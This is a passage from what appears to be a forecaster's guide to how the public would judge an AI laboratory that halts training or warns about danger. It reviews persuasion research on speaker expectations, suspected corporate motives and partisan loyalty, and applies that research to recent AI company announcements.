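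Scientists differ from the laboratory in what they know as well as in what they stand to lose. The laboratory may have tested an unreleased model that the scientists have never seen. If people find the laboratory more persuasive, the reason could be its access to the model rather than what it stands to lose by giving the warning. A fairer test would use outside scientists who had examined the same model and reached the same conclusion.

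Many people will already have heard scientists warn about AI by the time a laboratory halts. An experimenter could measure what the halt adds by giving all participants the scientists' warning and telling only half of them about the halt. The halt could add little if the scientists have already persuaded most of the people who are open to persuasion. It could also add more than expected if some people had dismissed the scientists as outsiders who didn't know what the laboratories knew.

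## Find out what the audience expected the speaker to say

Calling a laboratory a reluctant source assumes that the audience thought it would rather keep quiet. People who have heard its chief executive warn about AI every few months may not have thought so. The forecaster next needs to find out what the audience expected the laboratory to say, because psychologists who study speakers who take unexpected positions think that much of their influence comes from contradicting the audience's expectations.

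### From a wrong prediction to a changed mind

The *attribution account* explains persuasion by what listeners think caused the speaker to take his position. Wood (1978) describes the steps in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Before hearing the message, a listener uses what she knows about the speaker's interests, values and audience to predict what he will say. Afterwards, she asks why he said it. Her answer affects how biased she thinks he is, which affects whether she changes her mind.

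Suppose the owner of a fishing fleet tells a meeting of other owners that cod stocks are collapsing. Neither his income nor a wish to please the room can explain why he said this, so a listener concludes that the stocks probably are collapsing. If he had said that they were healthy, she could have explained his claim by either the state of the stocks or his income, and she would have given less weight to the first because the second was available. Psychologists call this *discounting*.

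A listener may expect even an honest speaker to mislead her. *Knowledge bias* is her belief that his values or background distort what he knows. If a lifelong conservationist says that cod are collapsing, she may think he is sincere but inclined to see collapse everywhere. *Reporting bias* is her belief that he is unwilling to say what he knows. If a politician gives the same warning to a room of conservationists, she may suspect that he is telling them what they want to hear.

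Eagly, Wood and Chaiken varied both knowledge bias and reporting bias in an experiment published in 1978. Participants read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes would put the company's finances at risk, and gradual ones might ruin a local river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech on the environmental side. His past ties to industrial or environmental interests suggested a knowledge bias. His audience, either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and tourism businessmen, suggested a reporting bias.

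According to Wood, the speech was less persuasive when the lawyer's background or audience had led people to expect it. He seemed sincere but biased when he had environmental ties, and insincere when he spoke to environmentalists.

If a company loses money by halting, people are less likely to suspect it of hiding its real opinion. But someone who thinks its staff see danger everywhere can take the halt as further proof.

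Wood then tried to trace each step of the account. She had 288 female undergraduates read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, Jim gave his views on free speech. In the second, he gave his opinion on restricting pornography on campus, always taking the opposite side from the reader. His opinion was surprising if he had championed free speech but wanted restrictions, or had opposed unlimited free speech but didn't want them. A comparison group learned nothing about Jim's views on free speech.

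When Jim took the unexpected side, readers thought that factual evidence had influenced him more, and they rated him as less biased. They didn't think him any more sincere, which makes sense if their suspicion was about what he knew and not about his honesty. (In the experiment with the lawyer, a similar question about the influence of facts had shown no difference, which Wood puts down to its wording.)

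The effect on opinions was less clear. Wood reports in her discussion that Jim was more persuasive when he took the unexpected side, but the overall test was only marginally significant. Neither version of Jim differed reliably from the one in the comparison group. One sentence in her results section reports the effect in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.

The comparison group also helps show whether people reward a speaker for defying expectations or only penalise one who fulfils them. Her readers seem to have done some of each. Compared with readers who knew nothing about Jim's background, they gave the facts more credit when he surprised them and rated him as less objective when he didn't. Wood adds that in Koeske and Crano's experiment, a speaker who said the expected thing was slightly less credible than one about whom people had no expectation, but just as persuasive.

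Wood used path analysis, which estimates how well each measure predicts the next after allowing for the others. Readers' explanations of Jim's position predicted how biased they thought he was, and perceived bias predicted how far their opinions moved. The explanations didn't predict opinion change directly. We would expect this pattern if the attribution account is right.

The links were weak, though. When Jim took the unexpected side, readers' explanations accounted for 10% of the variation in perceived bias. Together, perceived bias and the number of arguments readers remembered accounted for 21% of the variation in opinion change. Wood notes that defying expectations had a large effect on explanations, a smaller one on perceived bias and the smallest on opinions. A forecaster who measures only surprise or trust will therefore tend to overestimate how many people change their minds.

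Path analysis also can't establish whether readers judged Jim unbiased before or after he persuaded them. They answered the questions about him and gave their final opinions in the same questionnaire, so some may have called him unbiased because he had already convinced them. Wood and Eagly's 1981 paper *Stages in the Analysis of Persuasive Messages* appears to report the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

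Other theories can explain some of the same findings. *On the effectiveness of deviant- and conventional-appearing communicators* (Cooper, Darley and Henderson, 1974) describes a field experiment in which campaigners visited 120 householders and argued against the householders' views on sales and income taxes. The message was always the same, but unconventional-looking campaigners changed more minds than conventionally dressed ones.

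Wood counts this as support for the attribution account, but the researchers had predicted it from dissonance theory. On that theory, people feel uncomfortable about having chosen to listen to a view they reject. An appealing speaker gives them a reason for having listened. Without that reason, they can ease the discomfort by moving towards the speaker's view, without asking why he holds it.

### How surprise and trust affect attention to the arguments

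Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, proposed that people who would rather not think hard don't bother to check a speaker's arguments when they can assume he is truthful. In one of their experiments, they varied the strength of the arguments and whether the speaker took the expected side. As Petty and colleagues summarise the result, readers trusted the speaker more when he took the unexpected side, and the strength of his arguments then made less difference to their attitudes. This happened mainly among people who don't much enjoy thinking (those with a low *need for cognition*). People who do enjoy it paid attention to the arguments in either case.

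Petty and colleagues found the opposite when writers argued for a group other than their own, which surprised readers without gaining their trust. Among students with a low need for cognition, those who read an expected writer rated the tuition scheme 5.00 after strong arguments and 5.35 after weak ones, which was not a reliable difference. Those who read an unexpected writer rated it 6.07 after strong arguments and 4.45 after weak ones. Surprise apparently made these students read carefully when they otherwise would not have.

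A speaker who goes against his own interest also surprises people, but they can easily explain why he does it. In the scholarship experiment, 39% of the students who read the finalist's letter in favour of a rival described him, without prompting, as selfless or something similar. Nobody used such words, or called the writer selfish, when he argued for or against a group. Petty and colleagues think that people who have settled on such an explanation feel less need to study the message, even though it surprised them.

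Weak arguments should therefore work best from a speaker who has given something up, since fewer people will notice the weaknesses. Strong arguments gain most when the speaker surprises people without winning their trust. A laboratory that halts its own training might persuade people with a thin technical report, and a thorough one might go largely unread. If it urges the whole industry to slow down, more people may check its reasons, so it will need good ones.

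This forecast combines results from separate experiments. Petty and colleagues measured how closely people read messages from writers who went against their own group's interests, but relied on earlier work for speakers who went against their personal interests. They also didn't measure surprise and persuasion in the same people, so the idea that surprise caused the closer reading is an inference.

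How much people care about the topic may also matter. Wood found that readers remembered fewer arguments when Jim surprised them. But in a 1975 study of how a speaker's attractiveness affects persuasion, Eagly and Chaiken had found that people remembered the most when the position was unexpected.

Wood lists Eagly and Chaiken's 1975 study among those in which speakers who took unexpected positions were generally more persuasive. She suggests that the topics explain the difference in memory. Eagly and Chaiken's student audience had reason to care about the topics they used, which were the future incidence of venereal disease and the job market undergraduates would face. Wood's own readers rated the pornography issue as neither important nor unimportant. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may therefore study the reasons an AI laboratory gives even if they trust it.

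### When the audience expected nothing

The attribution account predicts no effect when the audience has no expectation, because nothing the speaker says can then surprise them. According to Petty and colleagues, people must think that the speaker or his group has an interest in the matter, and they must expect him to act on it. In a culture where people expect self-sacrifice, for instance, giving up a scholarship would be no reason for extra trust. Wood had direct evidence of this limit. Among readers who knew nothing about Jim's background, explanations of his position were not reliably related to how biased they thought he was.

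Someone who has never heard of a particular AI laboratory probably still expects companies to praise their products. Petty and colleagues point out that people can base an expectation on a speaker's past behaviour, the speaker's group membership, or their own beliefs about human behaviour in general. An AI laboratory's past behaviour and its role as a business can now lead an audience to opposite predictions.

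### What people now expect from AI companies

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, opens with the ordinary view that a chief executive's job is to sell the product without frightening the customers. It then describes several who did the opposite. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs and said he couldn't rule out that Claude was conscious. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, had predicted extreme disruption to society. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

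By September, 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who follow such stories probably expect another warning. This is an inference from how common the warnings have become, since neither the journalists nor the pollsters asked people what they expected to hear.

Repetition also makes each warning weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a halt raised a listener's belief in a danger from 0.30 to about 0.77, because she thought a halt eight times as likely with danger as without it. Suppose she at first judges a company's warnings in the same way. After hearing the company warn about one model after another, she may decide that it would warn with probability 0.90 if the danger were real and 0.70 if it were not. The next warning should raise a belief of 0.30 only to

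(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

If the company unexpectedly said nothing, her belief should fall to 0.03 / 0.24, or about 0.13. By then, she would learn more from its silence than from its warnings.

The same warning could still surprise her if it came from someone else, such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios reports that Huang has said low trust in AI is contributing to an innovation gap that China is winning, so a warning from him would go against both his business interest and his earlier statements.

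A halt in development is probably still less expected than a spoken warning. AI companies have warned far more often than they have stopped, and most people presumably expect a company to keep developing what it sells. But each halt makes the next one easier to predict, and people who know that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months may already expect similar delays.

A laboratory can also make its halt predictable by publishing the conditions under which it would stop. People who had read them would be less surprised by the halt, but they might give the laboratory credit for keeping its word, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Wood found that readers rated Jim as more consistent but less objective when he took the expected side.

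The laboratory's reputation also affects how people would explain a halt. Many people who have heard Amodei's warnings, apart from those who suspect hype, will already believe that he is worried. If Anthropic halts, they may see only a worried company acting on its worries, much as participants in the river experiment saw a lawyer with environmental ties as sincere but biased. They would have more trouble explaining a halt by a laboratory that had always dismissed the danger. If the attribution account holds for companies, the dismissive laboratory's halt should be more persuasive even if both laboratories sacrificed the same amount. This is a long extrapolation from an experiment about a small-town river, but researchers could test it.

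### How to measure the expectation

Forecasters can copy the method that Wood used. She gave 79 other students everything except the final message and had them rate how likely Jim was to take a given side. On a 15-point scale, they rated the expected side at about 12 and the unexpected one at about 4. They also rated Jim himself, which allowed her to check that readers didn't simply like one version of him more. For a laboratory's warning, the steps would be:

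1. Recruit people from the audience of interest who won't take part in any later test, because making a prediction might change how they react.
2. Tell them which laboratory will speak, to whom and on what subject, but not what it will say.
3. Have them rate how likely it is to reassure people, to warn and carry on, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, and to halt its own work.
4. Ask for their reasons, and ask separately whether they think the laboratory knows how serious the danger is and whether it would say so.

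The spread of the answers matters as much as the average. An average of 8 out of 15 for halting could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the audience is confident there will be a halt and the other half is confident there won't. In the second case, the two halves need separate forecasts.

The audience's reactions afterwards can show that the forecaster misjudged what they expected. Petty and colleagues asked people to rate their surprise from −3 to +3, and the averages were 1.84 for unexpected positions and −0.39 for expected ones. If people rate a halt around zero or lower, they largely expected it.

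If people explain the halt by saying the company has always been afraid of AI, they are attributing it to the company's background rather than to the facts. If they are surprised but trust the company no more than before, they may not think it gave up anything of its own.

If people react to a halt just as they do to an ordinary warning, they may have had no firm expectation of what the speaker would say. Wood suspected this had happened in some earlier experiments that failed to find the predicted effects, since few researchers had measured what people expected.

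## List the hidden motives the audience may suspect

A laboratory that stops training may surprise people, but they may still think it had a reason other than danger, such as wanting publicity or having a new model that wasn't ready. The forecaster needs to know which other explanations this audience will think of, because each one makes the halt weaker evidence of danger.

### How a cost and a suspected motive offset each other

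In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described two rules that people seem to follow when they work out why someone acted. One is discounting, as in the example of the fleet owner and the cod. The other is *augmentation*, which means inferring that someone had a strong reason to act when acting involved a sacrifice or a risk.

Suppose a listener thinks a laboratory's concern about a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so she expects it to be 5. The laboratory will halt if its concern, plus anything else it gains by halting, exceeds what it loses. If it halts when it would lose 6 and gain nothing else, its concern must be above 6, and she now expects 8. If it then occurs to her that the publicity is worth 4, its concern need only be above 2, and her estimate falls to 6. The laboratory would have to lose 10 by halting to bring her estimate back to 8. A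 gain she newly suspects therefore cancels out an equal loss. Suspicion had a similar effect in the earlier example, where it cut the listener's belief from 0.77 to 0.41.

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reviews evidence that people usually take behaviour at face value and assume that someone who does a good thing is good. They become more careful when they suspect a hidden motive. They also treat good acts as weaker evidence of character than bad ones, because everyone is under pressure to behave well and even bad people sometimes do.

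Friestad and Wright's *persuasion knowledge model* (1994) explains this suspicion. People learn over the years how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and they use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. For example, a shop assistant's compliment stops seeming kind once the customer sees it as a way to sell her a jacket.

Campbell and Kirmani (2000) used a flattering shop assistant to study when people become suspicious. When the motive wasn't obvious, people who were mentally occupied, as a customer would be, thought the assistant was more sincere than onlookers with attention to spare did. When the motive was obvious, both groups doubted the flattery. Someone who glances at a headline about a halt may therefore not suspect a hidden motive, unless a critic has already suggested one.

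### Good works by companies that people distrust

Yoon and her colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to a distrusted company calling a halt. In the first, 128 students read about a fictitious Belgian cigarette maker. Some read nothing more, while others learned, from either the company's own advertising or an independent monitor, that it gave money to cancer charities or to environmental ones. The second, with 124 students, used the oil company Exxon, with a newspaper article as the independent source. For Exxon, the environment rather than cancer was the cause related to the harm it did.

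Students rated the company from 1 to 7:

| What students learned | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about good works | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from the company | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from the company | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

People thought worse of the company when it gave to a related cause and advertised the gift than when it gave nothing. Its rating reliably improved only when it gave to an unrelated cause and someone else reported the gift.

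Students thought the company wanted to improve its image, no matter which cause it supported or who told them about it. They rated that motive about 6.6 out of 7 on average in both experiments, even in the conditions where the gifts helped. Their belief that the company also cared about the cause did vary. So a laboratory doesn't have to convince people that it gains nothing from a halt, as long as they believe it is also worried.

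In a third experiment, with 139 students, all the donations went to cancer charities and the students heard about them only from the company. The cigarette maker's rating rose to 4.17 when it gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million advertising the gift. With the sums swapped, its rating fell to 1.63. A nicotine patch maker that people already liked rose from 5.65 to 6.30 with the larger gift and fell to 4.21 with the larger advertising budget.

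Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of giving to advertising. But the company with the better ratio also gave nearly nine times as much, so the size of the gift may explain part of the result. They acknowledge making the differences starker than they usually are in a real market.

A laboratory's halt has both features that hurt the cigarette maker. It concerns harm from the laboratory's own product, and most people hear about it from the laboratory. But it should do better in one respect, because it changes the laboratory's business, at least for a while. Yoon and colleagues suggest that people expect such a change from a company that really cares, and the cigarette maker went on selling cigarettes.

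Good works can also help distrusted companies. In a larger experiment, 1,717 people rated 71 companies from various industries, and news of good works made companies with bad reputations more credible, but not those with good ones. That fits the career criminal Napolitano, who had more credibility to gain than a prosecutor would. However, all these company experiments measured opinions of the company, not whether people believed a warning from it.

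### Admitting what the company stands to gain

If people already assume a motive, hiding it can do more damage than the motive itself. In *When Is Honesty The Best Policy?*, Grier and Forehand proposed that people think less of a company for its self-interest only when that self-interest conflicts with the reasons the company gives. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes their experiment, in which 160 students read about good works by unnamed companies. For example, a software company paid its staff to teach people to use computers. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to help solve a social problem. In another, it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software.

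Companies that kept quiet about an obvious self-interest got lower ratings, while those that admitted it did not appear to be harmed. But students who hadn't noticed any self-interest rated a company lower if it admitted to some. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* describes the advantage of silence with such people as marginal, so candour is probably safer with a mixed audience.

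Terwel and colleagues (2009) found something similar with carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and stores it underground. They first asked each of 264 Dutch people about one of three environmental groups or one of three industrial companies involved in the technology. People trusted the environmental groups more (5.02 versus 4.27 on a seven-point scale), although they thought both kinds of organisation equally competent. The motives people attributed to each kind explained the difference in trust.

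The researchers then had 78 students read a report in favour of the technology. The report came from either environmental groups or companies and gave either an environmental or an economic argument. Trust was higher when the argument matched the motive people expected (4.12 compared with 3.55), though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. In a final experiment with 51 students, all the reports came from companies. Trust averaged 2.84 when the reports gave only environmental arguments, 3.84 when they gave only economic ones, and 4.10 when they gave one of each.

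The gap between 2.84 and 4.10 is very large (d ≈ 1.4), but each group had only about 17 students, so a forecaster shouldn't expect an effect of that size elsewhere.

This is consistent with the experiments in which unexpected positions made speakers more persuasive, because the companies took the position that suited them in every version and only their reason for it was surprising. Speakers seem to become more persuasive when they surprise the audience by giving something up, but less so when the surprise is a noble reason for doing what they would have done anyway.

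Suspicion can also affect what people think of the subject. In related work by Terwel, people who had reason to doubt an organisation's honesty were less willing to accept carbon storage when the organisation supported the technology than when it opposed it.

A laboratory that halts would therefore be wise to mention its own gain as well as the public's, for example by saying that the delay will also protect its trade secrets. The admission would do little harm to its credibility with people who had already guessed that motive.

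### Announcing bad news before someone else does

Lawyers and public relations advisers have a related tactic called *stealing thunder*, disclosing bad news about oneself before an opponent or a journalist can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested it on mock jurors in a criminal and a civil case. Damaging evidence hurt a side less when its own lawyer raised it first, apparently because jurors found that lawyer more credible.

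Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) did the same for an organisation in a crisis. People found it more credible when it broke the news itself, but the more credible they found it, the less severe they thought the crisis was.

If a laboratory discloses its model's dangerous behaviour before anyone else does, people might trust it more but worry less, which would work against a laboratory that wants to alarm them. The finding about organisations in a crisis may not carry over, because those organisations usually want to calm people down, while a laboratory that halts is telling them that the danger is serious.

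The tactic also depends on the audience not recognising it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that it stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it had been used on them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

### When people ignore a motive they know about

Unlike the audiences discussed so far, mock jurors can be remarkably slow to suspect a motive, even when a witness has an obvious reason to lie. The Jury Expert's *Defense Responses to Jailhouse Informant Testimony* (2014) describes two experiments by Neuschatz and colleagues (2008), who gave people the transcript of a trial with little evidence against the defendant. In most versions, a witness said that the defendant had confessed to him. The witness was an accomplice, a fellow prisoner or a member of the public, and half of these transcripts revealed that he had received something in return for testifying.

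Guilty votes rose from 26% without a confession to 71% with one, and rewarding the witness made no significant difference. In the second experiment, more than 90% of participants correctly identified whether the witness had received a reward. But when asked why he had testified, only 15% gave purely external reasons, such as the reward. The others mentioned personal reasons, such as guilt or sympathy for the victim's family, either alone or together with external ones.

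In a 2012 follow-up, some people learned that the prisoner had already testified as an informant in five or 20 other cases, and others heard an expert explain why such witnesses are unreliable. Neither changed the share of guilty verdicts. People saw a rewarded witness as more self-serving than an unrewarded one, but just as truthful.

They had good reason to be warier. The University of Arkansas's *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information* reports experiments by Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike in which a reward increased false reports of confessions but not true ones.

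People sometimes do discount testimony from a rewarded informant. Neuschatz and colleagues admitted that two of their tests had only a 10% and a 21% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. In a later experiment, 886 people watched video testimony instead of reading a transcript, and those who saw a rewarded informant found him less credible and convicted less often. In another experiment, a reward affected verdicts, but its size did not.

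The contrast with the cigarette maker may be partly due to what the researchers measured. Yoon and colleagues asked what people thought of the company, while Neuschatz and colleagues asked whether people acted on what the witness said. In the 2012 study, verdicts didn't change when people thought less of the witness's motives. People who think a laboratory is acting in its own interest may still believe that it has found something dangerous, particularly if it describes exactly what its model did. No experiment has tested this with a laboratory, and a confession is far more specific than most warnings about AI.

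### Motives that critics ascribe to AI laboratories

Critics offered several explanations within hours of Amodei's essay on the delay at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website openly sceptical of his plan, collected many of them.

**The model wasn't ready.** A user of the social network X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as heroic restraint. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress was inadequate.

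The delay looks the same from outside in either case. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in a prospectus issued in late October, before it sold shares to the public, so it's unlikely that the company invented the story for the essay. But the disclosure doesn't show that training could have started on time. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check this. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Amodei's September proposal would put such people inside AI companies, and their account would be more credible here than the company's.

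**Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules made for laboratories that can afford many lawyers let those incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. The user on X thought that Anthropic wanted the law to hold its competitors back while it caught up. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic is a leader protecting its position in the first and is behind its competitors in the second.

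Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. He estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the wait would erase much of the leader's advantage. The suspicion that a laboratory wants a pause in order to catch up is therefore less plausible if it is clearly ahead when it halts. Le Pogam's objection would be weaker if the laboratory halted whether or not others had to, and supported rules that small companies could afford to follow.

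A laboratory's request for rules is, by itself, weak evidence of its motives. It would make the same request if it wanted to hold back its rivals or if it sincerely feared that the whole industry was moving too fast.

**The speaker wants publicity or money.** Axios noted that describing AI as immensely powerful suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed AI chief executives' warnings to a mix of fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and some ego. Paul Keary of the consultancy Teneo said in their defence that some executives describe the warnings as genuine concern.

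Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that publicity will seem a less important motive if the halt costs the company much more than the publicity is worth, and if people hear of the halt from someone else. Postponing training probably also arouses less suspicion of this motive than withholding a finished model, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises what it can do.

Anthropic published its essay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion by selling shares, so readers may suspect that the company hid the postponement until it had investors' money. But the prospectus had told investors about the postponement before they bought.

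**It is getting ahead of bad news.** The audience may suspect that the laboratory has had an accident and is halting before anyone finds out. Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay addresses this, but the denial would make matters worse if an incident came to light later. A report by investigators free to publish what they found would be more reassuring.

A forecaster can ask an open question, such as "Why do you think the company did this?", to find out which of these motives people suspect. This question should come after the ones about the danger and policy. Grier and Forehand found that scepticism did the most harm when people thought about a company's reasons before they rated it, so asking about motives first may create some of the suspicion the survey is meant to measure.

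## Check whether party and group loyalty will override the source

Some people will decide whether to believe a laboratory based on whose side they think it is on, before they consider what it would lose from a halt. If they think it is on the other side, even a large sacrifice may not persuade them.

*Identity-protective cognition* means judging evidence and speakers in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that this can make sense for the person who does it. Suppose a man's friends all think that warnings about AI are an excuse to regulate business. He has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, because his opinion has almost no effect on what happens with AI, but he could lose friends by saying he believes the warnings.

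Loyalty could also change how large the sacrifice looks. Someone who thinks the laboratory is working for the opposing party may expect that party to reward the laboratory for halting, and so see little or no sacrifice in the same loss of revenue.

### When advocates switch sides

In 2007, Americans were arguing about whether schoolgirls should have to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, used the dispute to test how shared values affect trust in an expert. They measured the values of 1,538 adults on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see the most risk in the vaccine and egalitarian communitarians the least.

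Some participants read no arguments. Others read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, neither attributed to anyone. A third group read the same arguments under the photographs of two fictional academics, whose book titles showed their values. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, for example, and another *People Before Profit!* Which academic made which argument was random.

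The researchers then estimated how much risk each kind of person would see, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Advocates on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
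| Advocates on the opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Switching the advocates cut the gap by 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.47. Each group moved by about a third of a point when the advocate who shared its values argued against its usual view and the advocate it disliked argued for that view. The two groups moved by almost the same amount because the researchers built that assumption into their statistical model, so the experiment can't show which group was more loyal.

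The two groups also didn't adopt the view of public health officials, who recommended the vaccine. Both saw more risk than people who had read nothing. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a warning that brings the parties together has persuaded them of the speaker's view.

Loyalty had a limited effect. People's values and their closeness to the advocates together explained only 7% of the variation in how risky they thought the vaccine was. The analysis shows that people follow an advocate who shares their values. It did not account for how surprising each advocate's position was, so it does not show whether people give an advocate extra credit for breaking with his side.

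In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman looked at the reverse question, whether a scientist's conclusion affects how expert he seems. They described fictional scientists with excellent credentials who rated the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns as high or low. People were much more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert when his conclusion matched their own group's view. If people treat laboratories the same way, a halt may convince an opponent that the staff are sincere and still leave him thinking they don't know what they are talking about.

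Kahan and colleagues warn that trying to persuade conservatives through a conservative who says something unexpected can backfire if people suspect that someone arranged it. In 2007, Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered the first state programme of compulsory HPV vaccination. Observers took this as a sign that conservative opposition was weakening. Then it came out that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the state legislature overturned the order.

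The researchers prefer to have people with varied values argue on both sides, which would be easier to do openly. They estimate that this would remove less of the disagreement than having advocates switch sides. The gap was 0.50 when the advocates were equally close to the reader's values and 0.16 when they had switched sides.

### Speakers who went against their own party

Several political scientists have studied real parties, where a speaker who criticises their own side can lose allies. In *Shot by the Messenger*, Baum and Groeling (2009) showed people edited news stories, labelled as CNN or Fox News, in which members of Congress praised or criticised a Republican president over national security. Statements that hurt the speaker's own party changed opinions more than statements that helped it. Some messages were also more credible on a network that people thought was hostile to the message,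 such as criticism of a Republican president on a conservative network.

The researchers had trouble finding footage of Democrats praising President Bush, so they had to present Charles Grassley, a little-known Republican senator, as a Democrat and take some real Democrats' remarks out of context. Politicians may rarely make the statements that would be most persuasive.

When speakers disagree publicly with their own side, the news media may give them extra attention. Groeling and Baum compared politicians' comments between 1980 and 2003 with those that American evening news programmes broadcast. The programmes heavily over-represented criticism of a president by his own party. A laboratory that disagrees publicly with its political allies may therefore reach more people than one that says what people expect.

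Howell (2007) studied politicians' appeals about the Iraq War using more than 5,000 congressional speeches and three survey experiments. Appeals were most influential when they came from a like-minded source or clearly conflicted with the source's own interests. But appeals occasionally moved members of the opposing party away from the speaker's position.

Adam Berinsky's research on the "death panel" rumour comes closer to a warning about facts. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care reform falsely claimed that officials would decide whether sick and elderly people deserved treatment. Many people kept believing it despite corrections. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, cites polls in which 30% of Americans believed the claim in August 2009 and 33% in July 2010, after the reform had become law.

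Berinsky gave people news stories about the rumour and varied who, if anyone, refuted it. A refutation from a Republican could lead both Democrats and Republicans to reject the rumour. He explains this with Calvert's theory of biased advisers, since a Republican had political reasons to let the rumour spread.

A correction without that advantage had mixed results. In an experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013), politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, who had popularised the phrase "death panel", believed in the panels more strongly after reading a correction. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in more than who made the correction. Such backfires seem to be rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for them on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that corrections generally moved people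 towards the facts.

In *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe a similar experiment. Corrections from Republicans were the most likely to persuade people to accept the scientific consensus, although the size of the effect depended on the reader's party.

These results are encouraging, but an AI laboratory shouldn't expect the same response. A Republican politician who refutes the rumour belongs to a Republican reader's own party and also has something to lose, and neither experiment shows how much of the effect came from the loss alone. An AI laboratory has something to lose by halting, but most people don't think of it as one of their own. The experiments also concerned claims that experts could check, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast that a future AI system will be dangerous.

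Studies of foreign policy are a closer match for a halt, because they cover what leaders do as well as what they say. People often say that only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have gone to China. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) by asking Americans about a president who made peace overtures to a foreign rival. Respondents gave more leeway to a president with a hawkish reputation than to a dovish one. They had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they saw him as more moderate for doing so. The hawk kept his advantage whether or not the overtures worked.

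In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz found a similar advantage in arms control. A dovish president has to offer more to win support for a treaty, for example higher defence spending to reassure people who doubt he is tough enough.

But not everyone benefits from acting out of character. According to Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, American presidents have reason to act against their party's type, while members of Congress have reason to act in line with it. Perhaps presidents have more to gain from winning over the other party, and members of Congress have more to lose from disappointing their own. Similarly, a laboratory that depends on customers and officials from both parties may have more to gain from surprising people than one that depends on a few political allies.

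In AI, the closest equivalent to a hawk is a company known for wanting to build quickly and opposing regulation. If such a company halted development, it would be more surprising than if Anthropic did, because Anthropic is closer to a dove. People who share the company's politics would also be hearing the warning from a company on their side.

### Loyalty or different beliefs about whom to trust

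Most of these researchers explain their results partly by loyalty. A simpler explanation is that people on different sides sincerely disagree about who is reliable, an objection James Druckman and Mary McGrath made in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). Someone who wants only the truth will still reject a message from a source he thinks is unreliable, and to an observer he will look just like someone protecting his group.

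In many experiments, Democrats and Republicans judge the same evidence differently. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that the two groups usually start with different beliefs about the subject as well as different loyalties, so the experimenter can't tell which caused the difference.

The model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which an unreliable source reports danger half the time whatever the truth, shows how far beliefs alone can go. Suppose two people both give a scientist a 0.50 chance of being reliable, but one thinks there is a 0.90 chance that AI is dangerous and the other only 0.10. The scientist says it is dangerous. The first person should now think him reliable with probability

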